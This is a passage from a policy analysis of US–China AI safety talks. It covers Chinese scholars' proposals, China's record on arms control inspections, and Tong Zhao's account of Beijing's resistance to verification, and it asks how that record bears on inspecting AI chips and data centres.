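Xiao argues that distrust is a reason to talk. As AI systems grow more autonomous, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack, and if it already suspects the other side, it will assume an attack. She says talk of an "AI race" makes this more likely by presenting every advance as a threat and safety cooperation as weakness. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), an article for *Foreign Policy*, she suggests modest remedies such as naming emergency contact points in each government, setting up a joint technical group on testing, and drawing up voluntary lists of cyber activities that neither side should carry out with AI. She also complains that Beijing has not published an agenda for the official dialogue, which leaves Washington to shape it. Xiao is a deputy director of a Tsinghua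 centre, so someone in that position can evidently publish this kind of criticism. Neither that article nor her essay in the June report proposes a way for one government to check the other's compliance.

At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official talks. The aisafetychina coverage includes no comments by Zhao on verification, military AI or chips.

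Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, does discuss verification, but mostly as an obstacle. He writes in the CISS report that difficulties with verification and a lack of trust complicate any talks on AI and nuclear weapons. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so the two countries should break the process into steps and agree which ones to put off limits to AI. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection of essays by members of both delegations, Sun argues that human control must be "demonstrable", because many systems nominally under human control leave the person little to do except approve the software's choice. He doesn't specify to whom it must be demonstrated, so a military could meet this standard by showing the system only to its own government. Sun also wants advance notice of AI deployments and reports after operations, but each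 side would choose what to disclose.

Qi uses "verify" in a different sense, to mean establishing whether a dangerous anomaly is real, faked or spreading. He would limit an AI hotline to this job. Each side would send a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, how sure it is about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and what it has done to contain the damage. This proposal sensibly addresses the vagueness of the official incident channel and could stop a false alarm from turning into a fight, but neither government could use it to check whether the other was keeping an agreement. Qi acknowledges that neither country is likely to volunteer concessions on military AI.

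Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the most specific proposals on nuclear weapons. Under these, China and the United States would promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command, including by corrupting their data. They would also keep nuclear weapons off unmanned craft, first in places such as the Taiwan Strait and later worldwide. Satellite images might reveal an unmanned submarine at its dock, but would not show what was in its torpedo tubes. Jiang concedes that the proposals together fall far short of "credible and verifiable assurances" but defends them as better than doing nothing.

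Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai draws a lesson from cyberspace, where governments spent years on norms of responsible behaviour but lacked the technology to check compliance, and ended up accusing each other of violations. At the webinar, Lu advised concentrating on the technical side of AI safety, where agreement ought to be easier because nobody wants a system out of control. Lu did not say whether technical work would make compliance possible to check.

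The Americans in these talks are almost as cautious as the Chinese, so it would be a mistake to read Chinese caution as evasion. Kahl points out that a drone with AI looks much like one without it, and he shares the worry that inspections would expose secrets. He expects verifiable agreements on military AI to be difficult to devise and enforce, and suggests that the two sides exchange documents about testing, "not code", and announce exercises with drone swarms. His proposals cover routine encounters between the two militaries more fully than the Chinese essays do, but they don't include on-site inspections either.

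### Chips and the suspicion of American rules

Of the Chinese scholars, Xiao is the most direct about American controls on chips. She counts export controls among the policies that contradict Washington's stated wish to discuss shared risks, and asks both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. At the webinar she said that more sanctions also made the unofficial dialogue harder to hold. Sun's two essays and Jiang's paper do not mention the controls. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that former officials, scholars and people from industry discussed semiconductors along with AI at economic talks in Beijing in October 2025.

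The complaint about chips reflects a broader worry about who writes the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wrote in May 2026 that China would exchange incident reports and testing methods on a reciprocal basis but would not accept review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the dialogue, argues in an essay reprinted by the Philippine newspaper Inquirer as *AI's greatest risk* that American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models presents Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Qi replies to Chan that cooperation should proceed in small steps, and opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capability because they might hold back poorer countries.

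These objections would be weaker against a mutual cap on computing power that counted American chips too, but the scholars do not discuss one.

### What Europeans and AI scientists hear

Tsinghua CISS holds a parallel dialogue with European experts through the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. They held four rounds in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes two of the scenarios the experts worked through. In one, an AI system that advises naval commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one. In the other, an AI-enabled weapon causes unintended harm on land, and the experts have to work out who is accountable. The participants recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages, exchanging information about incidents, and building confidence in phases.

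Americans hear much the same message. The European summary contains no verification scheme and does not mention chip controls or nuclear weapons, although Jiang reports that some China–Europe talks have taken up human control of nuclear weapons. The summary is a joint text that attributes nothing to individuals, so Chinese experts may have spoken more freely in the talks than it shows, but they do not seem to have offered the Europeans anything they withheld from Brookings. CISS met both partners separately in Munich in February 2026 and discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors with each, according to its Chinese-language report *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026).

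Chinese computer scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin helped to found the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. In a statement from Venice in September 2024, the group asked for research into methods that would let states check AI developers' safety claims. The scientists added that such methods might in future let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. They listed independent audits and mechanisms built into chips as possible methods. Their proposal is close to Daley's scheme of declared training runs. In another statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for red lines that the world could verify.

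The scientists have an easier task than the security scholars because their statements concern the safety of the most advanced models and mostly leave out military systems. They also draft jointly with Western colleagues, so outsiders cannot tell which clauses the Chinese signatories pressed for and which they only accepted. Their latest statement concentrates on a threat that both governments already acknowledge. At a meeting in London in April 2026, they warned that groups with limited technical skill might gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year (Tsinghua Institute for AI Industry Research, 2026). Even so, Yao and Zhang have endorsed the idea that states should be able to check one another, so prominent people in China can raise AI verification in public.

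### Permission to discuss, and authority to agree

R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Tsinghua–Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". The talks can therefore move ahead of official policy. For example, Beijing can let a professor propose that countries give notice of AI deployments, and watch how Americans respond. When several well-connected scholars return to the same ideas over the years, as they have with human control of nuclear weapons and a channel for incidents, an American negotiator can reasonably expect Chinese officials to consider them. The security scholars neither propose nor rule out foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, so a negotiator can't assume the same for inspectors.

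The army's views are even harder to learn from such talks. At the webinar in January 2025, a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI compared, and at first nobody answered. Schneider then said that the United States had published its policies and that the American team was still waiting for China's. The arms control white paper has since set out principles, but it contains little about how the army applies them. The glossary group included staff from the National University of Defense Technology, which suggests that the army tolerates discussion of the subject, but they were there to define terms, not to say what limits or checks the army would accept.

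## China's record on inspections and Tong Zhao's explanation of it

China has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants hundreds of times, but it refuses to negotiate with Washington about the size of its nuclear arsenal. Tong Zhao, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has spent years trying to explain China's attitude. Zhao studied at Tsinghua and worked for the Beijing city government's foreign affairs office, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Tong Zhao*. He used to be based in Beijing and now works in Washington.

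Zhao's *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (2022) reviews public sources on mainstream Chinese thinking about verification and on China's general practice. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory with a centre for monitoring technology, published it. Public sources are good evidence of treaty positions but weaker evidence of what Chinese military planners tell each other. Zhao's later writing on nuclear policy also draws on private conversations with Chinese experts and examines motives in more depth.

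### The nuclear test ban

*China and the CTBT Negotiations* (Zou Yunhua, 1998), a sympathetic Chinese account, describes the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as the first major multilateral disarmament treaty that China helped to negotiate from beginning to end. China was still testing nuclear weapons and wanted to continue, which the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, gives as one reason the talks could not finish before 1996. In the last stage, Zou writes, China held out because it feared that other states would abuse on-site inspections and because it wanted every state capable of a nuclear test to join before the treaty took effect.

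The dispute over inspections was partly about what evidence could trigger one. The treaty has its own network of seismometers and other sensors, whose data all members share. A member could also base a request on its national technical means, such as its own satellites and sensors. According to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026), China opposed giving these the same standing as the shared network throughout the talks. The United States had far better satellites and sensors than China, so it would have made accusations much more often than it faced them. It could also have chosen which of its evidence to show.

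China lost that argument, and the treaty lets a request rest on either kind of evidence. It did better on the number of votes needed to send inspectors. China had wanted two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, or 34 votes, and the negotiators settled on 30. Sha Zukang, China's disarmament ambassador, still listed the inspection procedures among his disappointments, but China signed. Its negotiators had bargained to make inspections rarer and harder to abuse, without rejecting inspections in principle.

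China then prepared for the treaty slowly. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*, a paper Filarowski presented at a 1998 arms control seminar in Shanghai, was about the two countries practising inspections together. In 2013 the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that runs the sensor network, marked the installation of a station at Kunming, and China agreed to host a workshop on inspections. Global Times (2025) reported that the Kunming station was certified in October 2025. A sensor station is much less intrusive than a team of inspectors at a test site.

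China has never had to admit such a team, because the treaty is not in force. China and the United States have both signed but not ratified it. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control, accused China of conducting secret nuclear tests and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The accusation is based on a small seismic event near the Lop Nur test site, equivalent to about five tons of conventional explosive. US analysts think China muffled the blast by setting it off in a cavern or a containment vessel. Weitz of the Hudson Institute reports that China rejects the charge and that outside experts find it technically difficult to judge.

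The treaty's network reliably detects explosions of about 500 tons or more. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the data alone could not establish what caused the events and that the treaty's tools for smaller explosions would be unavailable until it took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The negotiators designed on-site inspections for this kind of dispute. If the accusation is true, it would be serious evidence against trusting China's word on AI, but nobody outside the two governments can currently determine whether it is.

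### Chemical plants and border troops

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best evidence that Beijing can accept foreign inspectors. The inspectors work for an international organisation in The Hague, and most of their visits in China have been to civilian industrial sites. They visit plants that the state has declared, check records and equipment, and may take samples to see whether a plant is making what its owner says. The inspected state can negotiate access and shield equipment that would reveal trade secrets.

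The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military one. No member has ever done so. China's record therefore shows that it tolerates routine visits to sites it has listed itself, but not how it would react if a foreign team wanted to see an unlisted building.

China has also agreed to inspections of its army. In 1996 and 1997 it signed two agreements with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan on forces near their shared borders. The 1997 agreement capped troops and major conventional weapons within 100 kilometres of the border on each side and let the parties inspect one another. It did not cover strategic nuclear forces.

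The order of events matters for Zhao's argument, because China accepted intrusive verification from Moscow, which had recently been its main enemy, only after the two governments had dealt with the quarrel that put troops on their border. They restored normal relations in 1989, settled most of the eastern part of the border in 1991, and promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim missiles at each other. They agreed to count each other's troops only after these steps.

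### Nuclear talks with Washington

China and the United States held talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, the first in nearly five years. Beijing suspended them in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. A Chinese official said Washington had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" that the talks needed, according to Feng's *Newsweek* analysis, *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*.

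Beijing also points to the small size of its arsenal, and has traditionally said it will not negotiate until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts to theirs. Feng puts the Chinese stockpile at around 620 warheads, roughly a tenth the size of the American or Russian one, and cites a Pentagon estimate that it will probably pass 1,000 by the end of the decade. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted that China had already ruled out discussing its numbers at the May 2026 summit.

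On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on subjects from oil products to the International Criminal Court. The nuclear point is two sentences long and includes no limits or inspections. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement that day did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first. China may have softened its position, or Xi may just have left the demand out of a short speech. Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese would stop building if he cut 2,000 weapons, so China still seems to be making the demand in private.

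### Why a weaker power fears inspection

Zhao starts from a fear among Chinese leaders that a stronger United States will exploit China's internal vulnerabilities. He describes it in *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Many Chinese strategists think the United States intervenes against militarily weak adversaries, and the American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 reinforced that view. The Chinese government expects a bigger arsenal to make Washington treat China as a peer and leave its core interests alone. Trump's greater caution over Taiwan looks to Beijing like proof that the buildup is working.

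Zhao's essay is about the nuclear buildup and does not spell out what the belief means for inspections, but it is easy to infer that an inspection that found a weakness would show the Americans where to apply pressure. Inspections could also make a small nuclear force easier to destroy. Suppose one country has 600 warheads and its rival has 5,000, and each has missile defences that can stop 100. A surprise attack would destroy 30 percent of the victim's warheads if their locations were secret, but 80 percent if inspections had revealed them.

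| Warheads that could still hit the attacker | Country with 600 | Country with 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locations secret | 600 × 0.7 − 100 = 320 | 5,000 × 0.7 − 100 = 3,400 |
| Locations known | 600 × 0.2 − 100 = 20 | 5,000 × 0.2 − 100 = 900 |

If both countries are equally open, the larger one still has plenty of warheads to retaliate with, while the smaller one has almost none. The figures are invented. A well-designed treaty would be meant to reveal how many weapons there are without revealing where each one is at a given moment, but the weaker country's government has to trust that the design will work.

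Secrecy also has drawbacks for China. Its DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Beijing has not disclosed how many have a nuclear role. Zhao writes that American experts often assume most do, which raises their estimates of China's regional nuclear force. Those estimates then contribute to the American buildup that Beijing fears. China would probably gain from some openness here, so he recommends starting with short-range systems.

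### Political assurances before technical checks

Zhao thinks the main obstacle to inspections is political, so better inspection methods might not be enough. According to the American account, Biden and Xi agreed in 2021 to move towards discussing "strategic stability". In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) writes that American and many Chinese experts use the phrase to mean a situation in which neither side can disarm the other, so neither has reason to race or strike early. China's leaders use it to mean the health of the whole relationship. They want Washington to accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist with it peacefully and respect its core interests, and they think the two countries should settle these questions before counting warheads.

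Zhao supports this reading by arguing that improvements in American missile defences and precision weapons, the usual explanation for China's missile buildup, do not account for it well. China did not expand its forces greatly after Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and American improvements since then have been gradual. The hundreds of new silos in the Chinese interior are also a poor answer to missile defence. Russia, with the same worry, developed new kinds of delivery system instead. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior Chinese experts were still describing the existing deterrent as largely credible. When the news broke, Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills, although citing an American threat would have been a convenient way to justify them publicly.

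Zhao concludes that Xi wanted a larger force mainly to change how Washington treats China. This explains the speed of the expansion persuasively, but it explains China's dislike of inspections less well. Zhao acknowledges that Russia already had a far larger arsenal and was bound by a treaty with Washington. Its choices are therefore an imperfect guide to what a smaller power should have done. Chinese experts also still raise the technical problem. Yuan reports in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* that Liu, of a Beijing institute for international relations, complained after unofficial nuclear talks that Americans seemed unwilling to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country could survive an attack and hit back. A promise by Washington to accept it would be a political assurance, but Beijing would judge that promise by the number of American interceptors.

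### Who is left to argue for inspections

Domestic politics makes the position harder to change. Zhao writes in the 2024 report that as Xi gathered power, nuclear policymaking became more closed and the traditional experts lost influence. Xi also lifted earlier leaders' restraints on the military's nuclear programme. His personal backing protects the armed forces from outside scrutiny when they decide how to carry it out. According to Semafor's summary of a later article by Zhao, many senior officials and experts don't know the government's nuclear strategy.

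The army has its own reasons to keep quiet. Xi's purges have hit the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear missiles, especially hard. Generals who fear looking disloyal avoid politically risky causes, and Zhao names arms control negotiations as one of them. An official who proposed letting Americans into a missile base would take a large personal risk, and the public benefit would be uncertain. Some officers may privately think inspections would serve China, but outsiders cannot know how many.

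Outsiders can check this part of Zhao's account least. The more closed a system is, the more the people who study it depend on published texts and on conversations with insiders, and Zhao describes the insiders he talks to as sidelined. His account does fit what outsiders can see, including the experts' surprise at the silos.

Zhao's explanation also allows for China to change its position. He notes that Beijing has responded better to collective international pressure than to demands from Washington alone, and has been more willing to consider proposals that involve all five permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty record supports this. China accepted inspections under the chemical convention and the test ban, both negotiated by many countries, and Zou lists a wish to keep up with world trends among its reasons for signing the test ban. Meier and Staack (2022), two German researchers,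 also found Beijing willing to engage more in arms control, and recommended that Europeans talk to it about verification. Zhao sees less pressure of this kind now that all five powers are expanding their nuclear programmes. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (September 2026), he saw little prospect of arms control agreements in the foreseeable future.

### Other readings of the same record

Rust, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, takes a more benign view of the secrecy. He reads the 2025 white paper as a tacit admission of a large expansion meant to strengthen a defensive posture. In his view, a sudden end to secrecy would not necessarily be good news, because it could mean that China was moving away from that posture. A country that plans only to retaliate needs its enemy to be unsure what would survive a first strike, and it has less reason to display its weapons than a country that wants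 to threaten others. Satellites have found the silos but cannot show which ones contain missiles, so secrecy still gives China some protection.

Feng, less charitably, thinks Beijing has learned that Americans will make concessions for the mere prospect of talks, and that it offers or withdraws dialogue to win concessions on other issues. As of November, Trump had still not approved a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Congress first cleared in January 2026. If Feng is right, China has no urgent need to decide whether it would accept inspections, because it gains more from talking than from an agreement. The three readings are compatible, since a government can be afraid of exposure, resentful of American policy and good at bargaining.

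American governments have been reluctant too. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, partly because some senators feared that other countries would cheat by muffling explosions underground. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* raises the same worry in support of the 2026 accusation. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In 2001 Washington rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. China now calls for such a system. In February 2026 the United States let its last nuclear treaty with Russia expire because it did not want limits that left China out.

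The biological case is the closest precedent for AI on the American side. Like AI, biotechnology was spread across private companies with valuable trade secrets, and its harmless uses were hard to tell from dangerous ones. The United States led the industry when it rejected inspections.

### Does the explanation carry over to AI?

Zhao's main analyses concern nuclear weapons, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay does not mention AI. *Tong Zhao*, a profile by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, lists a September 2024 item titled "Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence". The title fits his view that politics comes before technique, but it is not a theory of AI inspections. The application to AI that follows is inferred from his nuclear work.

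The argument from weakness applies most directly to chips. Dodge and Hochberg judge that China is behind in both advanced models and the hardware to run them. An American inspector who counted 30,000 working chips in a hall built for 100,000 would learn that export controls were hurting China. Serial numbers might also show how restricted chips had reached the country, and Washington could then close that route. Beijing might therefore want a cap that slowed American companies but still resist the inspections that would make the cap credible.

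Anyone who copies a trained model's parameters has the model itself, whereas an inspector who sees a warhead doesn't acquire one. The United States currently has the better models, so it has more to lose from such a theft, and American companies might well fight harder than Chinese ones to keep foreign inspectors out. Disclosure would also do less military damage than in the nuclear case, because large data centres are already visible from space and no country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack depends on hiding them, although some may do work for the armed forces.

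China has accepted hundreds of chemical inspections despite private owners' trade secrets, which is an encouraging precedent for inspecting commercial data centres. Negotiated access could protect a data centre's secrets in a similar way. But a chemical inspector can often learn enough from a sample, while an AI inspector would need to know what a computation was for, which means looking much closer to the secrets. Chemical weapons were also marginal to China's power by the time it gave them up, and its leaders are very unlikely to see AI that way.

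China has accepted inspections by international teams and, on its borders, by teams from countries with which it had made peace. Judging by that record, it would accept inspectors from a UN body more readily than American ones. Trump's government rejects international control of AI, so Washington currently rules out the arrangement that Beijing is most likely to tolerate.

If Rust is right that China is secretive chiefly to protect a small nuclear force, its objections to inspections should weaken at a commercial data centre, much as they did at chemical plants. If Zhao is right that the deeper cause is distrust of American intentions, China should object to American inspectors at any site. China's response to the Taiwan arms package could be a partial test. Beijing broke off nuclear talks over arms sales in 2024, so if Trump approves the package and the AI dialogue survives, Chinese leaders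 would seem to be treating AI as more separable from the rest of the relationship than nuclear weapons. If they suspend the dialogue, that would favour Zhao's explanation, or Feng's.
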